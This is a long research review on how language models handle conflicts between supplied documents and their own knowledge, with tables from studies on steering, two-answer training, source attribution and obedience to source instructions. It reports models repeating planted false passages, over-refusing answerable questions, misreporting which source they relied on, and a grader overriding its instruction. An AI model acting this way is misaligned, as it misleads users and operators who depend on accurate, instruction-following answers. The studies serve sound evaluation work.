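| CSKS | 52.4% | 57.2% | Output probabilities, plus two small models |

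Lou and colleagues mark their own score for following the supplied text as the best, although CSKS scored higher. The differences are small, and none of these dials reached 60% for following either it or the model's own knowledge. An operator therefore loses little by choosing a dial based on the access they have to the model.

Steering and pruning require control over the computation inside the model. The developer and anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware have this control, but an operator that rents a closed model and the operator's users do not.

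Context-aware decoding and CK-PLUG work from output probabilities alone. They need the probabilities of all the leading candidates for the next token, with and without the passage, and the program applying them must be able to choose that token itself. A company could offer this through a hosted service without revealing the model's parameters. Running the model twice would add considerably to the cost of each answer.

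CSKS can work without the full set of output probabilities. Wang and colleagues used it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model whose service returned probabilities for only the top five tokens. Adjusting those five raised the model's score on one set of questions from 51.2 to 93.5, but each question had only two options. In a longer reply, the token that the dial should favor might not be among the top five, and CSKS could not then select it.

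An operator who gets only text from a service can use these dials only if the developer offers one as a parameter, and otherwise has to rely on an instruction in the prompt. Users of a finished product likewise depend on the operator to offer them a dial. Whoever offers a dial would have to calibrate it, because the numbers mean different things in different methods. To favor context, Minder and colleagues set the position to 6, Lou and colleagues use negative strengths, and CK-PLUG uses 0. A slider for users would need labelled positions, and someone would have to check on each model that the labels match the model's behavior.

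## The case for showing both answers

Fixed rules, instructions and dials all require someone to choose a source before the model answers. Showing both answers removes that requirement. If the supplied text says Paris is in England, a user who asks where Paris is gets both "England" from the text and "France" from the model's own knowledge, without having to explain why they're asking. Showing both also helps people who can't tell which of their documents are reliable, because they can see where a document disagrees with the model and check there.

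Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argue that models should let users decide which answer to use. They want a model to notice when a passage conflicts with its own knowledge, locate the conflict in the passage, and give a separate answer from each source. When they asked GPT-3.5 for one answer from an altered passage and another from its own knowledge, it got both right only 3% of the time, because it usually returned just one answer. A more elaborate prompt, with words such as "solely" and "disregard" to keep the sources apart, raised this to 57%.

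Newer models still rarely mention a conflict when the false claim is plausible, which is when readers most need to know about it. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the share of replies that flagged a false claim fell from nearly all to about a quarter as the claim became more plausible. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini and two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning, which chat products tend to hide, but left it out of the reply. To show readers these conflicts reliably, a product therefore has to request both answers every time instead of relying on the model to mention them.

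### Training a model to give two answers

In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) trained a model to give both answers by default, one from the supplied text and one from its own knowledge. They fine-tuned T5, using up to 11 billion parameters, on questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. To the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania, with a passage altered to replace Ukraine with Brazil, the model should reply "contextual: Brazil, parametric: Ukraine".

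| Supplied context | Training examples | Target answer from the text | Target answer from own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 85,540 | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Counterfactual | 30,653 | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | 85,540 | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random | 85,540 | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

The training mix has fewer counterfactual examples because the name-swapping method of Longpre and colleagues works only when the answer is a name, date or similar item. Aharoni and colleagues also trained models on parts of the mix to see which examples mattered. They tested each model on 1,365 questions and counted only exact matches as correct.

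| Result, in percent | No counterfactual examples | No empty or random examples | Full mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text answer, factual passage | 80.2 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| Altered text answer, counterfactual passage | 64.6 | 76.9 | 84.9 |
| "Unanswerable", random passage | 35.6 | Not trained for this | 99.5 |
| Same answer given twice, counterfactual passage (lower is better) | 99.7 | 92.5 | 18.5 |

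Only the model trained on the full mix learned to give two different answers when the sources conflicted. The other models followed the format but nearly always wrote the same answer twice. The 99.5% for random passages is less impressive than it looks, because those passages had nothing to do with the question, while a search system's mistakes are usually closer to the topic.

The two-answer format did not itself make the model more faithful to the text. A model trained on the same mix to give only the text answer scored 85.0% on counterfactual passages, practically the same as the two-answer model. The format's contribution is the second answer, so its value depends on whether that answer comes from the model's own knowledge.

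### How the text leaks into the second answer

The accuracy of the fully trained model's own-knowledge answers varied with the passage, although an answer from memory should not depend on the passage. These answers were correct for 31.1% of the questions with an empty context, 30.2% with a random passage, 44.7% with a counterfactual passage and 74.9% with a factual one.

Training explains much of the last figure. With a factual passage, both target answers are the same, so the model can learn to copy the first into the second. For counterfactual passages, Aharoni and colleagues suspect that the model uses remaining hints about the true answer. For example, a passage may name Brazil but still describe a country that borders Poland, Slovakia and Hungary, which points to Ukraine. The model also sometimes repeats the passage's false answer as its own knowledge. When a passage named Robert Remak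 instead of Sigmund Freud as the founder of psychoanalysis, the model gave Remak as both answers.

The leak is most misleading when the two answers agree, because a reader would naturally take agreement as independent confirmation. The answers matched 93.6% of the time with factual passages, but for at least 44% of the questions, the own-knowledge answer was right with the factual passage and wrong without any passage.

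The choice of target answers probably made this worse. The own-knowledge target was always the correct answer, whether or not T5 could produce it without the passage, so training rewarded T5 for finding the answer in the passage. Knowledge-aware fine-tuning avoided this by using the model's earlier answers as targets when the text supplied none. T5 also seems to have repeated answers it learned during fine-tuning. On questions whose answers did not appear in the training set, its own-knowledge accuracy with an empty context was only 7.4%.

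The surest way to keep the document from influencing the model's own answer is to ask the question in a separate run without the document. This requires a second run, and the question must make sense on its own. If the newspaper reader asks "Is this true?", the product must first copy the claim into the question.

Pham Van and Tran's partial remedy is to run the model six times to collect notes on its own knowledge of the facts in the context, and count how many runs produce each note. The model then reads the context and the notes, and writes what the context states, what its own knowledge is, and whether the two agree. The notes helped Llama-3.1-8B less than the larger Qwen model. When the context was wrong, they raised Llama's accuracy on questions it could answer unaided from 12.0% to only 32.2%, so it still missed most of them. The context can also influence the notes, because they refer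 to facts in it.

### Can a model report which source it used?

A shorter reply could give one answer with a label, such as "from your document". This works only if the model can identify the source of its answer accurately.

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what a model's report about the source of its answer depends on. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache and uses them to process later tokens. The values stored for a question depend on which document came before it. The researchers gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question, such as "What is the capital of France?", and let them answer. They then edited the cache before asking whether the answer came from the document or from the model's knowledge.

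| Edit made after the answer | Source reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Delete or replace the document's stored values | 0% |
| Replace the question's stored values | 7 to 100%, depending on the model and the direction of the swap |
| Replace the stored values of the question and answer together | 100% |

The replacement values came from a run with a different document. The wording of the question stayed the same throughout, and so did the wording of the answer when the researchers also replaced the answer's values. These models' reports of their source therefore depend on traces left while they were answering, not on comparing the answer with the document afterwards.

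This is encouraging, since such traces could record what happened. But the experiment does not show how often reports are true, because Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the original report matched the one they expected. They also could not tell whether the traces record that the document *contained* the answer or that the model *used* it. When the document correctly gave Paris as France's capital, the models named the document as their source, even though they had also answered "Paris" without it.

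Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, removed information to test directly whether models had used it. They asked models questions along with a suggested answer, and told them to finish with a line stating what they had relied on. A suggestion counts as influential if the model adopts it but gives the same answer in at most one of four runs without it. It counts as non-influential if at least three of those runs produce the same answer. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a model credits influential suggestions and how often it leaves non-influential ones uncredited, so guessing scores 0.50.

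The table gives results for suggestions from users on 1,708 questions.

| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with CREDIT | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

GPT-5.5 did best of the eleven leading commercial models. CREDIT, the training method that Zhou and colleagues propose, takes a model's own replies, keeps the reasoning and the answer, and rewrites only the final line to match the result of the removal test. On a smaller main test, CREDIT raised the scores of four open models from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning left its final line at 0.50, although its reasoning scored 0.74.

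The method also helped Qwen3-8B with supplied text, raising its score from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on passages that argued for false answers to science questions. The model hardly improved when the information was in the system prompt, where operators usually put their instructions (0.62 before training, 0.63 after).

Across all the kinds of information tested, the trained Qwen model was still wrong about one time in six. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 cases in which it had failed to credit an influence, and in 32 of them it presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge. They warn that readers may take "RELIED ON: none" as proof, but they did not test how readers respond to such lines.

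Models' statements about themselves may be unreliable more generally. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour and found that asking about "capable AI agents in general" produced equally good predictions. Predicting behaviour is a different task from reporting on a finished answer, but the result is a reason to prefer a check that needs no self-report, such as running the model again without the document. If the answer changes, the document probably mattered. The second run also supplies an answer from the model's own knowledge that the document can't have influenced. With several documents, though, identifying which one mattered requires a further run for each.

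### Leaving the decision to the reader

Showing both answers, even accurately, helps only if readers use them well. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that they might. In its experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from prepared AI responses. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. But participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the response linked to sources. Showing a conflict between two answers might make readers similarly cautious. However, the contradictions in this experiment appeared in explanations of wrong answers, so any added doubt was useful. If a correct document conflicted with a mistaken model, readers could doubt the document instead.

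How often this happens depends on how accurate the documents are. If the airline's policy pages are right in 19 conflicts out of 20, then 19 of every 20 two-answer replies will put the model's wrong refund period beside the right one. The passenger asked because they didn't know the period, so they are poorly placed to choose between the two.

Other experiments give little reason to expect readers to choose well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. The more confident they had been beforehand, the less likely they were to adopt an AI answer that contradicted their own. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice answered more questions than people without it but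 got fewer right, unless they were paid for accuracy. None of these participants saw a document's answer next to a model's, so how readers handle that choice remains largely untested.

### Long replies and programs that need one answer

Showing both answers takes little space when each is a single word, but it takes more when other conclusions depend on the disputed fact. For example, a refund request made after 17 days fails under the airline's new limit but succeeds under the old one that the model remembers. The reply then has to give both limits and both outcomes, and a long report might need two versions of whole sections. The model could mention only the conflicts that change the conclusion, but then it would again be judging what the reader needs to see.

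A program that issues refunds automatically can't act on two answers at all. For such cases, Pham Van and Tran add a selector, a small trained classifier that estimates the probability $q$ that each candidate answer is right. It gives the best candidate if $q$ is above 50% and otherwise abstains. This cutoff assumes that a wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains. If a wrong answer costs $c$ times as much, answering is worthwhile only when

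$$q - c\,(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 4$, the program should answer only above 80% and could send the remaining cases, with both answers, to an employee.

A cutoff is reliable only if the probabilities it uses are accurate. Pham Van and Tran trained their selector on facts from a database. On a different set of questions with mostly altered documents, it gave Llama's answers an average 49% probability of being right, but only 18% of them were. Before letting the selector approve refunds, an operator would have to check it on the operator's own documents.

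## Whether models obey the setting

Telling a model to answer only from a company's documents doesn't help the operator if the model still answers from memory. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer from either the supplied text or their own knowledge, as instructed, and the models obeyed both instructions on most test pairs. But few operators train their own models. Most write an instruction into the prompt and rely on the model's general training to make it comply.

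A model told to use its own knowledge has to ignore the claims in the supplied text. A model told to use only the text has to give the text's answer even when it learned a different one, and has to decline when the text contains no answer. Models give the text's answer far more reliably than they decline when there is none.

### One false sentence, two instructions

In Jeripity Venkata's tests, models nearly always followed a false sentence when given no instruction. A further test examined whether instructions change this, using 100 questions, mostly about films and other creative works, each with a false sentence presented as a document. One prompt told the model to answer only from the document. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge instead.

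Under the text-only prompt, all five models followed the document almost every time, whether the subject was famous or obscure. Under the own-knowledge prompt, the share of replies that still followed the document ranged from 6% for GPT-5.5 to 71% for DeepSeek V3. Those percentages appear to leave out replies that matched neither the document's answer nor the expected one. The table includes all 100 replies to the own-knowledge prompt, with counts reconstructed from the published rates.

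| Model | Document's false answer | Expected answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The first three models almost stopped copying the false sentence, but Gemini gave neither answer about half the time. Some of those replies may have been appropriate, because a model told to use its own knowledge should say when it has none. Llama and DeepSeek obeyed much less often. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, since DeepSeek still repeated the false sentence for 39% of the most famous subjects.

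The 5% figure is probably optimistic for other kinds of text. GPT-5.2 usually answered wrongly when Sun and colleagues told it to ignore a plausible passage that contradicted its own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata used a single bare sentence and warned the model that it might be wrong, which probably made the sentence easier to ignore.

### Telling a model to use only the text

Even when the text contains an answer, small models can be sensitive to how the instruction is worded. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) tried ten phrasings on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested each model only on false passages it had rejected when given no instruction. The best phrasing made Gemma accept 99.4% of them. But "based on the context" ranked fifth of the ten for Llama and last for Gemma, so an operator who switches models may have to rewrite the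 instruction.

Text that contains no usable answer is a harder test. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, built 959 multiple-choice questions for it, each with "Insufficient information" as one of five options. One kind of question asks for a state's minimum wage on a given date, such as California's on 1 January 2015. Each question comes with three short passages:

- The correct passage gives the wage for that state and date.
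- The inapplicable passage makes a true statement about something else, such as California's wage a year later.
- The false passage takes the figure from the inapplicable one and assigns it to the date in the question.

The last two passages therefore point to the same wrong answer, but only one of them contains a false claim. Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, first with no instruction about sources. They then told the models to use only evidence that applied to the question, not to correct that evidence with outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the evidence was missing or contradictory.

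The table shows how often the models gave the response this instruction requires. The row for the correct passage alone covers all the questions, while the other rows cover only those that each model could answer correctly unaided.

| Supplied text | Required response | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inapplicable passage | Insufficient information | 12.17% | 77.85% |
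| False passage | The passage's false answer | 75.38% | 69.43% |
| Correct passage | The correct answer | 98.68% | 91.26% |
| Correct and inapplicable passages | The correct answer | 98.82% | 93.84% |
| Correct and false passages | Insufficient information | 1.74% | 44.48% |

When the models had only an inapplicable passage, the instruction cut the share of misleading answers from 29.26% to 15.06%. Most of the remaining misleading answers came from one model, OLMo-2-13B, which still chose them 62.6% of the time, while the other five averaged 5.5%. Correct answers fell from 56.84% to 6.99%. The operator had asked for this drop, because those correct answers had come from the models' own knowledge.

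The drop in accuracy with the correct passage is a real failure, because the passage contained the answer. The models chose wrong options almost 8% of the time, up from about 1%, while abstention rose only from 0.16% to 0.80%, so excess caution doesn't explain the drop. Most of it came from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which answered 78% and 81% of the questions correctly under the instruction, while the other four models scored at least 93%.

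On average, the instruction also made the models slightly less likely to follow a false passage, even though they were supposed to follow it. The rate of following it rose from 78% to 94% for Gemma-3-12B but fell from 64% to 43% for Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues caution that their instruction combines several rules, so the results don't show which rule caused which change.

### Declining when documents fall short

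Models can hold back what they know when the text plainly contains nothing useful. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered questions about facts in Wikidata and were scored from 0 to 1 on how well the words of their answers matched the correct ones. When the prompt supplied no facts, they scored 0.299 if allowed to use their own knowledge and 0.035 if told to use only the provided facts. When the prompt supplied facts about an unrelated subject and told them to use only those, they scored 0.005.

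Documents in a real product are seldom so obviously useless. For *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with 491 real queries from the logs of Chinese enterprise systems, covering fields such as energy, medicine and law. In 227 of their test cases, the retrieved documents were on the right topic but lacked the information needed to answer. The researchers constructed 215 of these gaps because few occurred naturally in the logs. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer in 42.7% of these cases, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct declined in 6.6%.

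Some of the prompts included explicit rules for handling evidence, such as reporting missing information instead of estimating it. Miao and colleagues found that these rules made only two of the 13 models significantly better at declining to answer, although they helped all 13 point out contradictions between documents. A contradiction is visible in the text, but to report a gap, a model must work out what the answer would require and then notice that it is missing. The comparison is rough because the prompts with the rules came with different questions from the prompts without them.

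Each instruction in this test also contained about eight requirements, including format and tone. On questions with irrelevant documents mixed in, the best model met 84% of the individual requirements but met all of them in only 27% of its replies. A source instruction that works on its own may therefore work less well inside a long operator prompt.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models could answer from a passage and introduced a flaw, for example by removing a crucial name or giving two different revenue figures. Models had to answer or return a code for the type of flaw. The best scores for correct refusals were 73.0% with one document (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1). A refusal with the wrong code counted as a failure, so the models refused more often than these scores suggest.

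Refusing more often is not enough, because a model can refuse indiscriminately. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. The questions it should have answered contained slight flaws that a careful reader could resolve, so it would probably refuse less often with ordinary documents. An operator who measured only wrong answers would consider GPT-4o the safest choice, then find that it refused many customers' answerable questions.

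More reasoning may not help. Muhamed and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning before it answered, and its refusal accuracy improved by less than one percentage point. In tests by Miao and colleagues, the reasoning version of a large Qwen model declined correctly 18.1 points more often than the standard version, but the two versions also differ in training. Training seems to matter. Preference training more than tripled the refusal accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, although the largest OLMo reached only 19.3%.

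### Telling a model to put its own knowledge first

The clearest evidence for the other direction comes from FutureBench. Lai and Huang wrote two prompts that rank the model's knowledge above the passage. Adversarial-Aware is their warning about misleading passages, which also tells the model to trust its own knowledge if the passage conflicts with it. Knowledge-Anchor tells the model to settle on an answer before reading the passage and to keep that answer if the passage contradicts it. Both let the model use the passage carefully when it has no relevant knowledge.

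The table shows how often five models gave the false answer planted in the passage when asked about events from before their training ended. The ordinary prompt let them use both the passage and their own knowledge. "Known" means that the model had answered the question correctly without a passage.

| Model | Known, ordinary prompt | Known, Adversarial-Aware | Unknown, ordinary prompt | Unknown, Adversarial-Aware |
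|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 12.9% | 76.4% | 54.1% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 13.8% | 53.8% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63.2% | 29.8% | 91.6% | 68.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 47.8% | 92.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 53.5% | 94.0% | 84.5% |

The columns for known facts measure obedience. The instruction helped every model, but GPT-4.1 mini still abandoned its own correct answer more than half the time when told to keep it. Some of these cases may not be disobedience, because a fact counted as known after a single correct reply, which could have been a lucky guess. The high rates for unknown facts are not violations, since the prompt let the models use the passage for those facts.

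Lai and Huang tested Knowledge-Anchor only on o4-mini, with 902 questions about events after its training. The model gave the planted answer 84.1% of the time with Knowledge-Anchor, 82.3% with the ordinary prompt and 75.2% with Adversarial-Aware. These results are little evidence of whether models would obey Knowledge-Anchor on familiar facts, because o4-mini rarely had an answer of its own to keep. It could answer only 10% of the larger set these questions came from unaided.

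The result suggests that the warning about deception has an effect beyond that of ranking the sources. On these recent events, however, Adversarial-Aware also lowered o4-mini's accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points, while Knowledge-Anchor made no significant difference.

### When a scorer mistakes format for obedience

These comparisons are valid only if the scoring program extracts answers equally well from replies to both instructions. In the study with Wikidata facts, the strict prompt, which allowed only the provided facts, required replies to begin with "Answer:", the label the program searched for first. The permissive prompt, which allowed outside knowledge, set no format, so a reply such as "Paris is the capital of France" could lack the label.

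The scorer had a backup method for reading free text. When the supplied facts were correct, the strict prompt appeared to lower the score by 0.045 with the backup on and to raise it by 0.039 with the backup off. Both differences were statistically significant, and both came from the same replies. The backup had recovered answers from 76 replies, all to the permissive prompt, so collecting more data would not have settled which figure was right.

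A fair test would request the same format under both prompts and confirm that the scorer reads both sets of replies equally well. The problem does not affect the drop from 0.299 to 0.035 when no facts were supplied, because the backup recovered no replies in that comparison.

Jeripity Venkata's program scored free replies by searching them for the expected names, which can misjudge a reply that contains both answers, such as "The document says England, but Paris is in France." Ho and colleagues found that searches of this kind count some replies as following a passage that the model had rejected. Llama and DeepSeek may therefore have obeyed the own-knowledge instruction somewhat more often than the table suggests. MisleadQA avoids this problem by restricting every reply to a single letter, and FutureBench avoids it by asking only for the final answer.

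Sun and colleagues warn that language models used as judges can be biased by their own knowledge, which could lead one to mark "England" as wrong even when the task was to report what the text says. Lai and Huang reduced this risk by giving their judge both the true and the planted answers. A second judge agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 200 replies, but no human checked the labels.

### From trivia to company documents

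When the text contains an answer, models obey an instruction to use only the text better than an instruction to use their own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata's experiment is the best evidence, because it tested the same models, questions and false sentences under both instructions. FutureBench also supports this, since a prompt that simply gave the passage priority led all five models to repeat about 97% of the planted answers. However, those answers concerned recent events that the models knew little about.

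The order reverses when the text has no answer, and sticking to the text becomes the harder setting to obey. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely copied a false sentence once told to use their own knowledge, while no model in EnterpriseRAG declined even half the time when the documents didn't have enough information to answer. The models and tests differ, so the size of the gap means little. The contrast still matters for products because a company's documents often lack the answer, whereas most trivia tests with counterfactual passages always supply one.

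Suppose a passenger asks whether an airline refunds tickets after a death in the family, and the airline's policy pages cover refunds but not bereavement. The model has probably learned what airlines usually do. Under a text-only setting, it should reply that the policy doesn't cover this case, but it may instead present the usual practice as the airline's own rule. A test that swaps "France" for "England" cannot detect this failure.

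In another respect, trivia is harder than company documents. A model's training data probably states many times that Paris is in France but may never mention a small airline's refund period, so the model has less competing knowledge to set aside when answering from the airline's document. High obedience on false trivia should therefore carry over to short questions whose answer appears in one clear sentence. It is weaker evidence of obedience on long documents or on questions that require a calculation. Jeripity Venkata also cautions that earlier findings from artificial conflicts did not transfer reliably to real retrieval systems.

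There is little public evidence from products. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, has a setting called "Allow AI to use general knowledge". Switching it off should restrict an agent to the sources its builder has specified. An undated Microsoft support article describes a customer who switched it off but whose agent still seemed to mix general knowledge into its answers. The article says that the setting "may not be functioning as intended", but it also advises checking that the setting really is off. It gives no failure rate and reports no controlled test, so it shows only that Microsoft considered the problem worth documenting.

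An operator can get better evidence by testing its own product. If the airline removes the refund page from a test copy of its help service and asks how long passengers have to claim a refund, a model that obeys the setting can only reply that the documents don't contain the answer. If it gives a number of days, the number must have come from its own knowledge or from a page about something else.

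## Whether a setting beats a fixed default

A model that follows its setting still gives the wrong answer when someone has chosen the wrong source. A fixed default doesn't require anyone to choose, so a setting is worth having only if people choose well often enough to make up for the errors that wrong choices add.

A calculation with invented figures shows how often that is. Assume that each conflict offers two candidate answers and that exactly one of them is what the person needs. The text has that answer in 70% of conflicts, so a model that always follows the text scores 70%. With a setting, a person picks the right source with probability $c$, whichever source that is, and the model obeys with probability $o$. The reply is right if both succeed. It is also right if both fail, because a model that disobeys a mistaken setting gives the other answer:

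$$S = c\,o + (1-c)(1-o)$$

If people choose correctly 90% of the time and the model obeys 85% of the time, the score is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%. If they choose correctly only 75% of the time, it is 67.5%, and the fixed rule does better. With $d$ as the fixed rule's score, the two break even at

$$c^* = \frac{d + o - 1}{2o - 1}$$

which is about 79% here. Other figures give very different thresholds.

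| Text is right | Model obeys | Correct choices needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 50% |
| 70% | 85% | 79% |
| 70% | 95% | 72% |
| 80% | 85% | 93% |
| 95% | 85% | Impossible |

In the last row, even perfect choices between the text and the model's own knowledge would score only 85%. An airline whose pages are right in 95% of conflicts should therefore keep a model like this one set to follow the text.

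The formula treats the person's errors and the model's as independent, which probably overstates the setting's benefit. People are most likely to trust a false passage when it is convincing, and models follow convincing passages most readily, so a model error will seldom cancel that mistake. If the two errors never coincided, the 78% would drop to 75%.

The comparison also puts the setting at an unfair disadvantage by assuming that the model always follows the text under the fixed rule but only 85% of the time when told to. In the tests by Jeripity Venkata, models told to use only the document followed it almost every time. If the model always obeys the text position, the setting changes the answer only when someone selects the model's own knowledge. The gain over the fixed rule is then $o\,(c - 0.7)$, where $o$ now measures obedience to that selection alone. The break-even point drops to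 70%, however often the model obeys that selection. But Wang and colleagues found in MisleadQA that a text-only instruction can lower accuracy even when the passage is correct.

### How much one setting should cover

A setting can cover a whole deployment, a conversation, a question or a single claim within an answer. A broader setting requires fewer decisions, but it can't be right as often.

Suppose an operator runs two services with equal numbers of conflicts. The text is right in 95% of conflicts on the first service and 45% on the second, which searches old forum posts. With one setting per service, the operator does best by choosing the text for the first and the model's own knowledge for the second. Those settings pick the right source in 95% and 55% of conflicts, or 75% overall, which is still below the 79% threshold.

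The task can also change within a service. Sun and colleagues built five tasks from the same facts, and the right reply to a contradictory passage isn't the same for all five.

| Task | What a correct reply contains |
|---|---|
| Copy out the sentence that answers the question | The text's answer |
| Answer from the passage alone | The text's answer |
| Answer from own knowledge, with the passage as a distraction | The model's answer |
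| Combine the passage with own knowledge | Both answers, with the contradiction explained |
| Answer from two retrieved passages that disagree | Both answers, with the contradiction explained |

Always following the supplied text suits two of these tasks. A switch between the text and the model's own knowledge suits those two and one more. The remaining two need an option to show both answers. A single setting for the whole conversation would also not work for the newspaper reader, who wants a summary first and criticisms later.

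When the task determines which source the model should use, though, the task's designer can choose almost perfectly. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o graded another model's answer about a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. The answer repeated this advice, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although it was supposed to judge the answer by the passage. On 50 examples checked by hand, GPT-4o's agreement with a human grader was 0.79 on a scale that corrects for chance, compared with 0.90 between two humans. Someone who builds such a grader can set it once to use only the text. The setting works only if the model follows it, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on questions meant to be answered only from the passage when the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than when the two agreed.

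Different claims in one answer may need different sources. If a passenger asks whether a refund is possible after 17 days and whether the law allows longer, the first half of the answer should come from the airline's policy and the second probably from elsewhere. Neither the passenger nor the airline can choose sources for claims the model hasn't written yet, so a program has to, as in the adaptive methods that adjust each token.

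A setting can combine an instruction to the model with a change to how it generates text. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) let a person choose between two modes for each question. In strict mode, the model is told to answer from the passage. In truth mode, it is told to treat the passage as possibly misleading and give the factually correct answer. Their method, Intent-Guided Decoding, also adjusts the output probabilities token by token wherever the passage and the model's memory disagree. It starts with a 90% probability of trusting the passage in strict mode and 30% in truth mode, then revises this according to how confident the model is when using each source.

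They also ran the method without these two starting values, so that only the prompt specified the mode. With false passages, Qwen2.5-14B's rate of following the text in strict mode fell from 90.1% to 83.4%, and its rate of correct answers in truth mode fell from 73.7% to 63.1%. Using a person's coarse choice of mode to set the starting value therefore added about 7 points in strict mode and 11 in truth mode, even though the method already made fine adjustments automatically.

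### Which default a setting has to beat

A fixed default could also be sceptical of the text, and this may be harder to beat than one that always follows it. The table uses the same experiments to show how often Qwen2.5-14B with the full method gave factually correct answers in each mode, when the passage was right and when it was wrong. Each row is an average over three datasets.

| Passage | Strict mode | Truth mode |
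|---|---|---|
| Right | 86.2% | 81.4% |
| Wrong | At most 9.9% | 73.7% |

The 9.9% is 100% minus the 90.1% of replies that gave the passage's false answer. On these figures, truth mode gives more correct answers unless more than 93% of passages are correct. A permanently sceptical model would therefore give people who only ever want the truth most of the benefit without a setting.

The test favours scepticism, however, because the false passages concerned facts that the model often knew. Without any passage, the model answered 61% to 93% of those questions correctly. It would do far worse on a small airline's refund period. Truth mode is also the wrong choice for someone who wants to know what a forged document asserts, because when it works, it gives the true answer instead of the document's. A setting has its clearest advantage in cases like this, where two people need different answers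 from the same text.

Pham Van and Tran prove a general version of the argument for a case where services differ only in how often their documents are right. If that share is $\pi$, the score of any fixed rule is a straight line between its score on wrong documents, $S(0)$, and its score on right ones, $S(1)$:

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

A decision-maker who knows $\pi$ can choose the best rule for that value. The best attainable score is therefore at least as high as any fixed rule's score, and higher wherever that fixed rule is not optimal.

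Their results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B show two such lines. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A plain prompt scored 70.5 on right contexts and −63.9 on wrong ones, while Astute RAG, a method that draws out the model's own knowledge first, scored 40.1 and −8.4. The lines cross where about 65% of contexts are right. The plain prompt scores higher above that point and Astute RAG below it, so an operator needs some idea of how reliable its documents are to pick the better default.

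When its reliability setting matched the true share of correct contexts, Pham Van and Tran's system beat the best fixed method by 21.3 points with half the contexts correct and by 11.4 points with three-quarters correct. With 90% correct, its 3.5-point lead was too small to distinguish from chance. These leads overstate the setting's contribution because the system also uses notes on the model's knowledge, and removing them lowered its score by 21.7 points in a separate test.

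The setting doesn't have to be exact. On the full test, where a quarter of the contexts were intact, the overall score stayed between 43.4 and 45.3 as the stated reliability varied from 10% to 50%. This is reassuring for an operator who can only guess, but it also means the setting made little difference in that range. It mattered much more at the extremes. When the contexts were wrong, the score fell from 17.9 at a stated reliability of 25% to −63.7 at 99%.

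*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of fixed methods. It tested seven ways of changing how models use context, on up to 11 models, with three kinds of passage: relevant and accurate, relevant but contradicting the model's knowledge, and irrelevant. A reply counted as successful if it followed a relevant passage or, when the passage was irrelevant, kept the answer the model gave without any passage. The score therefore rewards following relevant text and ignoring irrelevant text, even when the relevant text is false or the model's earlier answer was wrong.

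No method did well in every test. On Natural Questions and on DRUID, a set of real fact-checking cases, the average gain over an unmodified model was close to zero, because methods that helped with one kind of passage hurt with another. PH3, which switches off selected attention heads, made models follow contradictory passages more often in one of its modes but did badly with irrelevant ones. Several methods were nearly perfect on CounterFact's contradictory passages, which are single artificial sentences, but did not make similar gains on the realistic sets.

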